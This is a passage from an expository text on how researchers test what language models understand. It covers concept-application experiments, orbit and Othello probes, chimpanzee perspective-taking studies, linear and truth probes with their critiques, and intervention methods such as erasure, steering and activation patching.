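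Suppose some people think a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, others think 5, 8 and 5, and the rest think any three lines will do. Asking about one poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 is enough to identify who understands the definition, because only they will reject it. But a model might accept any poem whose second line has seven syllables. It would pass the test by rejecting the same poem, yet wrongly accept one with lines of 9, 7 and 9. A keystone for people is therefore a sound test of a model only if the model misunderstands in the same ways people do.

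Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to say whether something was an example, to produce an example that met given requirements, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. Economics students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for signs of bias.

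The paper reports failure rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing. For classifying, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1, which means the models classified about 27% of the examples wrongly. The other two figures are plain error rates. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme as required, and then said that it didn't rhyme.

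Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. That seems too strong, because plenty of people can explain a sonnet, write a bad one and see that it is bad. The paper gives examples of failures that someone who understood the concept would supposedly avoid, but reports no human error rates to compare with the models'. It does answer the objection that one definition is too easy a test. Requiring a model to also classify several examples correctly made its later answers only modestly more reliable.

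In a further experiment, which needed no outside judge, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate conversation, said which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in less than 2%. So contradictions of this kind are not a general feature of language models. They also don't show which answer was wrong, or whether the model misunderstood the concept or only wrote carelessly. The study does establish that a good definition from one of these models, all from 2024 or early 2025, was weak evidence that it could apply the concept.

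### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately in the seventeenth century, but he did not know why they moved as they did. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and the sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn this law.

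Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation predicted) above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples, since it would already have the quantities in the formula. This network saw 1% of the true forces in our solar system and still predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five separate samples and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does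 not depend on distance. When they gave the masses and positions directly to a simpler model, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

The general method is to see how a system generalises from a few new examples, which depends partly on what it has already learned. Vafa and colleagues call this an "inductive bias probe", though it doesn't involve reading activations. They also applied it to networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They gave board positions random labels and trained the networks on a few of them. They then checked whether the networks gave the same label to games that reach the same position, and often gave different labels to games that reach different positions.

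On the second measure, all five types of network did worse after learning Othello than without that training. They tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one but still got the legal moves right. Knowing which moves are legal is enough to predict moves, so the Othello training had done little to make the network keep track of the rest of the board.

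Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long record of past positions. When limited to the two latest positions, it developed internal states corresponding to Newtonian forces.

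The original network still showed no sign of having learned the law, but this result refutes the general conclusion that a transformer can't learn physics from predicting orbits. However, two successive positions are exactly what is needed to determine the next one with Newton's equation, so the researchers had built part of the answer into the design. The network that fitted ellipses could be said to know the shape of an orbit without knowing what causes it, so we also need to specify which fact we are testing for.

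### Do chimpanzees know what others can see?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about chimpanzees. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across a room that held two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* recounts that subordinates preferred the piece only they could see and went for it even before the dominant had started to move, so they seemed to know what the dominant could see.

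The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that a chimpanzee could do this by responding to the direction of the other's head. It might have learned that a dominant animal usually takes food it is facing, without any idea that the animal sees it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* calls an animal that uses such rules a "behaviour reader". The objection is hard to answer because the only way to tell what another animal sees is from its behaviour and surroundings.

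Some rival explanations are easier to test. One is that chimpanzees avoid any food that a dominant has looked at, as if it had an "evil eye". *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested this with three buckets, two of them holding food. The competitor had watched someone fill one of these two but not the other. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the bucket that the competitor knew about, since that food had probably gone. When the subject chose first, it had no such reason to avoid either bucket. A general fear of food that others have seen would not explain the difference.

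Another apparent success did have a simpler explanation. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees avoided whichever of two equal food sticks looked longer from a competitor's side, as if they knew how it looked to the competitor. But a control test showed that this stick looked more attractive to the chimpanzees too. When the experimenters removed that difference, the effect disappeared, so the chimpanzees had probably assumed that the competitor wanted what they wanted.

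In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test of Povinelli's kind of objection, and Povinelli later recommended a version of it. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from outside except for the colour of their rims, but it can see through only one pair. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. The wearer's head and posture are the same with either pair, so only an animal that applies its own experience to the wearer can tell whether that person can see.

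Katja Karg and colleagues used this principle to test chimpanzees in 2015, with screens instead of goggles. Both screens looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side during the test, but the chimpanzee had earlier learned that it could see through one of them. The chimpanzees used this experience in an experiment where they competed with a person for food, but not in another where they had to decide whether to follow a person's gaze. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a similar test, which dogs failed.

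The chimpanzees' success in the competition is strong evidence against the idea that they only follow rules about heads. A sceptic can still say they learned that one screen blocks the way between a face and the food, which is less than having an idea of seeing. But the sceptic then has to accept that chimpanzees can apply what they learned about themselves to someone else, and much of the dispute was about whether they can.

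The same design would suit a language model because it makes the system work out what a new sign means. An experimenter could invent two kinds of folder, let the model discover by trying that it can't read files in one kind, and then ask what a second program will do with a file in each. The model could not have learned the answer in training, so an answer that fits what it discovered would be better evidence than any number of questions about familiar folders.

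### Failures that do not show ignorance

If Karg and colleagues had run only the gaze-following experiment, they would have concluded that chimpanzees could not use their own experience in this way. Chimpanzees generally do better when they compete than when they cooperate, perhaps because competing over food is more natural for them. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A test measures performance, which tiredness, haste or unfamiliar instructions can make worse.

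The human results on HANS illustrate how people can get a question wrong even when they know the answer. McCoy and colleagues paid people online to judge some of the sentences and included ten very easy questions as a check, such as whether "The doctor saw the lawyer" follows from itself. Of 200 people, the researchers excluded 105 for getting at least one of these wrong. Those people had spent about four seconds on each question, and they surely knew that a sentence follows from itself.

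People also take shortcuts. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an earlier study said that Jerry had played the violin. But BERT's errors on HANS came mainly from the word-matching rule, and people's did not. The 95 people whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept were right about equally often when the rule helped them (75%) and when it misled them (77%). Three people with training in linguistics got 97% right overall.

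Changing the demands of a test can change a model's score as much as it changes a person's. Yuan and colleagues showed LLaMA 2 Chat 70B three solved examples, which were supposed to help, but it got only 3.6% of the misleading word-matching pairs right because it said "yes" to almost everything. When they gave it no examples and asked it to reason step by step, it got 69.7% right. Anyone who had tried only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

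This excuse has limits, since a defender could blame any failure on the test's demands. It is convincing when changing those demands removes the failure without giving away the answer, as happened with LLaMA and the chimpanzees. Retraining BERT on HANS-like sentences is different, because the retraining may have given it an ability it lacked before.

### What answers alone leave undecided

Two systems can get almost the same score in different ways, as the horse classifiers did. Better tests can rule out the copyright tag, and then the blue strips, but a system may still rely on a cue that nobody suspects.

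A wrong answer doesn't show whether the system lacks the information or has it and doesn't use it. BERT scored 0% on sentences with subject and object exchanged, which could mean that it couldn't tell who did what to whom. But other researchers had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore thought that BERT probably still had this information, and that MNLI had not taught it to use it when judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's answers on HANS could not confirm this, because they would have been the same if it lacked the information.

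## Probing experiments: what can be read from a network's internal states

Researchers have to look at BERT's activations instead of its answers to find out whether it had information that it didn't use on HANS. Most use a linear probe, a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They run the model on several hundred statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in France". For each statement, they save the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes at the last token, and label the list 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns a list x into a probability that the statement is true:

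p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The term w·x is the sum of the numbers in the list, each multiplied by its own weight. The constant b is added to this sum. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive total gives one near 1, and a large negative total gives one near 0. The training program adjusts w and b until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities, but it doesn't change the language model's own weights.

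A model with eight billion weights typically computes about 4,000 numbers per token at each layer, but this example uses only two. Suppose training gives the probe weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1.

| Statement | Activations | Total | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (training, true) | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Lima is in Peru (training, true) | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
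| Lima is in France (training, false) | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Paris is in Peru (training, false) | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Oslo is in Norway (new, true) | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Oslo is in Peru (new, false) | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |

The probe wasn't trained on the two statements about Oslo, yet it scores the true one higher, so its AUC on this tiny test is 1. If we plot the activations as points, the weights (2, −1) give a direction, and points further along it get higher probabilities. Researchers who find such a direction for truth often call it a "truth direction".

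### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe might do well because of what it learned in its own training, rather than because of anything the network had computed. Hewitt and Liang studied this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A powerful probe could memorise that "cat" is a noun and use the activations only to identify the word.

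Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. The network could not have learned these made-up labels, so a probe can do well on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

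A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have reached most of its accuracy on the real parts of speech by memorising. With 10 hidden units, it still scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech but only 80.6% on the random ones.

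Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify.

Control tasks have their critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by the selectivity measure, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the best. Evidently, a control score can depend on the activations as well as the probe, even when the labels are random, because activations that make words easy to tell apart help any probe memorise the labels.

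### Why activations hold no more information than the text

A more fundamental objection comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They take probing to be a way of measuring how much information activations R carry about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. For English parts of speech, a probe reading BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23.

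Their proof has two steps. First, BERT computes its activations R from the sentence S, and no calculation can add information about T that the sentence lacks, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). Second, two different sentences almost never produce the same activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations, which gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S). The two quantities are therefore equal, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This would be true even if BERT had learned nothing about grammar.

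The same argument applies to truth. Anyone with an atlas can tell from the words "Oslo is in Norway" that the statement is true. A complex enough probe could contain the equivalent of an atlas, recover the sentence from the network's activations and look up the answer. It could then classify the statement correctly even if the network had no knowledge of where Oslo is.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, just as decrypting a letter makes it readable without adding to its contents. But they point out that nobody had a good measure of how easy extraction is, and that the number of layers in a probe isn't one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, so that a probe's complexity counts against it.

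Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. A probe reading fastText's lists left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, while a probe reading BERT's left 0.23. BERT's use of context therefore removed only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. They measured no gain from BERT in six of the eleven languages they tested. A probe's high score can mostly reflect what the words reveal without context.

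One experiment partly answers the objection in the case of truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, such as "The salmon is a fish". All four had an AUC of 1.0 on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the same network with random weights. The random network's activations presumably still differed from one statement to the next, so by Pimentel's argument they contained just as much information about truth. Simple probes could extract it only from the trained network, so that network had evidently done most of the processing needed to separate true statements from false ones.

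### When another property goes with truth

A probe can detect a property that the network has computed but that differs from the one the probe was trained to detect. For example, true statements tend to be more predictable than false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama 2 70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. A probe that detected only probable text would do very well on both.

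With "not" added, the correlation was negative, at −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false.

In the earlier example, suppose the first number in each activation measures how closely a city and a country are associated, not whether the sentence is true. "Oslo is not in Norway" might then have the same activations as "Oslo is in Norway", and the probe would give this false sentence a probability of 0.73. "Oslo is not in Peru", which is true, would get 0.27. The AUC would fall from 1 to 0.

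Researchers can design a control for a correlated property if they suspect it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into a run without the reasoning. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 comparisons, with an average lead in AUC of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but they may still rely on some other cue that nobody has thought of.

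### Truth probes with and without labels

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published a truth probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers that read activations from one of two language models, OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about one subject. *Usable XAI* (2024) gives its accuracy as between 60% and 80%.

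The title of their paper claims more than this test could show. The researchers supplied the statements and the models only processed them, much as a person can read "Lima is in France" and recognise it as false without lying.

A few months earlier, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Labels limit a truth probe to questions that people can answer, but a method without them might also work on harder ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical fact that if "Yes" is the right answer to a question, "No" is wrong.

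For each question, CCS makes a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two copies consistent probabilities. Training minimises this sum, averaged over all the pairs:

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term, the consistency condition, is 0 when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. But a probe could achieve that by giving every answer a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The total is 0 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

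A probe that got every answer backwards would also reach 0, so the researchers need another way to find out which end of the direction means "true". They also remove the average difference between the two sets of copies to stop the probe from detecting the words "Yes" and "No".

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model were likely to be consistent in the way that truth is. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. A probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the question mentions an animal. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so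 the probe gets a perfect score even though it detects mentions of animals rather than truth.

A defender of CCS can reply that a linear probe will find only the properties of this kind that are prominent in the activations, but then the method depends on truth being prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent feature left may not be knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition has a similar problem, because a state that marked what was true in a consistent novel would also meet it.

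### Negated statements and the direction of truth

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed when "not" was added to the statements. CCS had similar difficulties. The negated statements required no new facts, so the probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in their training examples but not in the negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a better choice of training examples would help. They used three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and simple statements that the models very probably had the information to judge, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Besides logistic regression and CCS, they tried a simpler method, which takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. In the table about Paris and Lima, those averages are (2.5, 1.5)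 and (0.5, 2), so the direction is (2, −0.5). Logistic regression can tilt its direction away from truth to avoid interference from another feature, but subtracting averages does not have this problem.

Some probes transferred strikingly well between subjects. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with half using "larger" and half using "smaller", were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words in the 13B and 70B models. The two kinds of statement share hardly any superficial features. Adding opposite statements to the training set also improved transfer, presumably because features such as close association no longer predicted the labels.

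To test whether the truth probes were only detecting probable text, the researchers trained other probes on passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on plain Spanish translations, where truth and probability are correlated, but worse than chance on datasets where they conflict. So the truth probes must have been using something besides probability.

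Marks and Tegmark found that in a 13B model, the direction from false to true statements using "larger" was opposite to the direction for statements using "smaller". In a 70B model, one direction separated true from false statements of both kinds. They suggest that larger models develop more abstract features, but acknowledge that their statements were too simple to show whether the models represent truth or what people commonly believe.

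### Truth probes on unfamiliar wording

A probe may fail on new kinds of statement because it learned the wrong direction, even though the network still separates true statements from false ones along another direction. To rule this out, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a new probe for each altered version of their data. They reasoned that if even the new probe did badly, the problem must be in the network's internal states.

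They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. For each model, they used a linear probe, a copy of Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, and a method that asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and from three question sets: MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects; OpenBookQA, which requires some reasoning; and TruthfulQA, which contains many popular misconceptions.

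They measured how unlike the training text a statement was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. A statement has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives each token a probability of 1/10, and 50 if it gives each one 1/50. In a check on one OLMo model, whose training text is public, statements with higher perplexity did contain rarer sequences of words. Across the versions of one data set, the correlation was −0.69.

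All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. The AUC fell on all four data sets as typos, stray punctuation or unusual word order raised the statements' perplexity. It fell at similar rates whether or not Llama had answered the original MMLU question correctly. Haller and colleagues concluded that the models' knowledge was shallow and depended on a statement's exact form.

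That conclusion requires the changes to leave both the meaning and the difficulty as they were. Not all of them do.

| Change | How the researchers made it | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random changes to characters | A name, number or symbol, and so the claim itself |
| Stray punctuation | An extra mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | How easy the text is to read, and how it divides into tokens |
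| "Yoda" word order | A program rearranges the clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | Who did what to whom, when the new order is ambiguous |
| Translation | A program translates the text into French or Spanish | The meaning, if the translation is wrong, and the reading skill required |
| Negation | A program adds "not" | The truth of the statement, on purpose |

Changing one letter in "Thallium has the symbol Tl" can produce "Ti", the symbol for titanium, which makes the statement false while its label stays "true". If typos did this to one true statement in ten, even a perfect truth detector would have an AUC of only 0.95. Haller and colleagues concede that some of the changes are unnatural, but they report no check by human readers of whether the altered statements kept their meaning or became harder to understand.

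Adding stray punctuation is the best of the tests, because it rarely changes what a statement claims. But a mark every five characters makes text hard for people to read too, and a person's knowledge of Norway isn't fragile just because they can't read a badly printed sentence about it. A fairer test would first ask the model to restore the original sentence, and count only the cases where it succeeded.

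The choice of layer may also have exaggerated the fall. Haller and colleagues picked the layer where each probe did best on the original statements, then used the same layer for the altered ones. If a network needs a few more layers to process garbled text, a probe on a later layer might still have separated true statements from false ones.

The size of the effect is hard to judge. Haller and colleagues summarise it for each model as the slope of a line relating AUC to perplexity. For the neural-network probe on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. They call these slopes standardised, but a slope standardised in the usual way can't go below −1, and one on MMLU was −5.30. Most of Gemma's slopes were near zero, which might mean that its internal states are robust, or only that its perplexities cover a much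 wider range. For several linear probes on Gemma, both the slope and its margin of error were 0.00, which could also happen if a probe did equally badly on every version.

The study shows that truth becomes harder to read from the internal states of most of these models when text is damaged or unusual. It doesn't establish how much of this comes from fragile knowledge and how much from trouble processing the text.

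### Truth probes across logical forms and question answering

Bao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by testing whether one probe could work in many settings. They first trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with a version of the 70B model that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues therefore attributed the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann had found to weaker models rather than to the probes.

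However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success. A probe with an AUC of 0.55 would be only slightly better than guessing, and nobody could use it to tell what a model had recorded as true. The trend across models is therefore better evidence than the number of successes for any one model.

Probes for Llama 3.1 8B also passed this test on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three of the topics they did noticeably better with "and". Probes trained only on plain statements worked on trivia questions and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where they ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. When Bao and colleagues put five solved examples before a question, making three of the example answers wrong hardly changed the probes' results. The probes seemed to respond to the truth of the last answer, not to the general reliability of the text.

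In a practical test, the researchers had Llama answer each trivia question 20 times and used a probe to discard answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.29% to 64.06%. Out of every 1,000 answers, the probe discarded about 159 of the 447 wrong ones and 39 of the 553 right ones, so it let through nearly two-thirds of the errors. The probe had clearly found something related to truth, but it often missed errors, or the network's internal states lacked the information needed to detect them.

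### Statements a model can neither affirm nor deny

A model may have no information about a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that most truth probes don't account for this, because they must place every statement between "true" and "false". A score in the middle could mean that the model's information is inconclusive, or that the probe works badly.

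The researchers wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither". They mixed these with real claims about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion weights. To be fair to the two-way probes, which only sort statements into true and false, they used further labelled examples to decide when a score was clear enough for a single verdict, and counted the answer as "neither" when it wasn't. The two-way probes still often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false.

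Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that classifies statements as "true", "false" or "neither". It uses every token in a statement and combines three linear probes, one for each label. It did better than the two-way probes and transferred better between subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so truth and falsehood were not two ends of one line.

A probe could recognise an invented name such as "Staakess" as an unfamiliar string of letters without detecting whether the model has any information about the claim. Testing the probe on another subject doesn't remove this cue, because all three subjects used invented names. Real but obscure facts would be a better test, because the name of a small town might appear many times in the training data without the model learning which country the town is in. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented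 statements may not capture how models represent real gaps in knowledge.

Obscure facts also make the labels "true" and "false" less reliable. The researchers give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau would have no basis for rejecting it. A probe trained to label the sentence false is fitted to what people know about Bissau, which may differ from what the model has learned.

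### How far the results can be reconciled

Haller's and Bao's teams appear to disagree about negation. Haller's team found that adding "not" hardly affected the AUC of the two probes that read activations, and blamed the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported on the probes. Bao's team blamed the models. But Haller's team trained new probes on the negated statements, while Bao's team reused probes trained on the plain ones. Both results would follow if a weaker model separated true from false along one direction for plain statements and another for negated ones.

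Haller's result on negation is also weaker evidence for a robust representation of truth than it looks. Suppose a network records only how closely Oslo and Norway are associated. A close association would then go with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A new probe trained on negated statements could do as well as the original by having the opposite weights, even though the network's internal states did not reflect the word "not". Only a single probe that works on both kinds of statement can rule this out, and some of Bao's probes did work on both in the larger models.

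In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can fail even when the information is still present in the model's activations. They trained a linear probe to tell whether a model's answer to a question was right, using activations from just after the prompt "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe's AUC was 0.815. It fell to 0.650 when the prompt was changed to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", but a new probe trained for that wording reached 0.805.

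They then repaired the old probe without any labels. They kept each question and proposed answer the same, changed only the instructions, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Most of the differences lay along a few directions, typically eight, which evidently concerned how the model should express its answer. With those directions removed, the old probe reached 0.802 on the "incorrect" question. The original probe had mixed information about whether the answer was right with information about whether to say "Yes". Some of the older failures on negated statements may have had a similar cause, although there the "not" was in the statement rather than in the question about it.

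This can't explain the fall that Haller and colleagues found, since they retrained their probes for each change. Findings on model size also differ. Marks and Tegmark, and Bao and colleagues, found a more consistent direction in larger models, but Llama 3.1 70B looked the most fragile of its family under two of Haller's three methods. One possible reason is that larger models predict most text better. If the same typos raise their perplexity by fewer points, the slope will be steeper even when the AUC falls by the same amount. Handling logic well and coping with damaged text may also be different abilities.

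The results on invented statements are easier to explain, because a probe can separate true from false among facts a model has learned and still give meaningless scores where the model has learned nothing. This may be partly why Bao's probe failed to flag so many wrong answers to trivia questions.

Based on these studies, larger models probably have internal states from which a simple probe can read something close to truth, across several subjects and logical forms. A probe's score alone can't show whether the network uses those states, so Marks and Tegmark, and Jang and colleagues, also changed activations along their probes' directions, which shifted the models towards the corresponding answers. It's still unclear whether the states track truth or common belief. To test this, researchers could train a probe on plain facts and then apply it to popular misconceptions, which should score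 low if the probe tracks truth and high if it tracks common belief. TruthfulQA contains suitable questions, but Haller and colleagues both trained and tested their probes on it, so those probes could have learned that familiar-sounding claims are often false.

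## Intervention experiments: whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe may be able to read information from a network's activations even though that information has no effect on the network's output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with block letters that spell a word and are thrown into a pond. Somebody with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it.

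To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the network's activations while it is running and see what happens to the output. Pfungst could change only what Hans saw, but researchers can change any number inside a neural network and run the same input again.

### Erasing, steering and patching

The simplest intervention is to switch off some neurons and see what the network gets worse at. This test is crude because a single neuron usually helps encode several properties, and switching it off damages all of them. Newer methods change one direction in the activations and leave the rest unchanged.

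One of these methods erases a property from the network's activations. In a version that Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, we first train a linear probe for the property. The probe's direction was (2, −1) in the earlier example about cities. We erase that direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. "Paris is in France" then moves from (3, 2) to (1.4, 2.8), and "Paris is in Peru" moves from (1, 3) to the same point, so nothing later in the network can tell them apart. But "Lima is in Peru" becomes (0.8, 1.6) and "Lima is in France" becomes (0.4, 0.8), so a new probe might still find a difference. We therefore train another probe on what is left, erase its direction too, and repeat until new probes can no longer detect the property. Then we let the network finish its calculation. If it does worse at a task that depends on the property, it was probably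 using the property.

A variant reverses the property instead of removing it. In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", which is outside the clause "that the man holds". In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's activations at the verb, either to encode wrongly that the verb was inside such a clause or to encode more strongly that it was outside. If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose between "is" and "are", the first change should cause more errors and the second fewer. Millière and Buckner cite the experiment as evidence that BERT does use them.

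Steering adds a direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a typical recipe for Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. The researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread", and saved the 5,376 numbers that layer 37 computed at the last token. They did the same for 100 unrelated nouns and subtracted the average, which left a list v of what was distinctive about "bread". While the model was working on some other text, they replaced its activations h at that layer with

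h + αv,

where α is the strength, usually 4. If the strength is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model writes nonsense.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. As Millière and Buckner describe it, researchers first run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". Finally, they run the Germany prompt again but replace one component's activations with those saved from the France prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Researchers can repeat this for each component to find which ones matter. They can also patch activations between a base model and its post-trained version.

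Erasure tests whether the network needs the information, while steering tests whether adding it is enough to change the output. Patching a whole component has the advantage of using activations the network itself produced, though in response to a different prompt.

An intervention that doesn't change a network's answer is hard to interpret. The network may have two components that can each produce the right answer, so erasing only one changes nothing. Similarly, if lightning and a grease fire would each have burned down a house, preventing only one of them would not have saved it.

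### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

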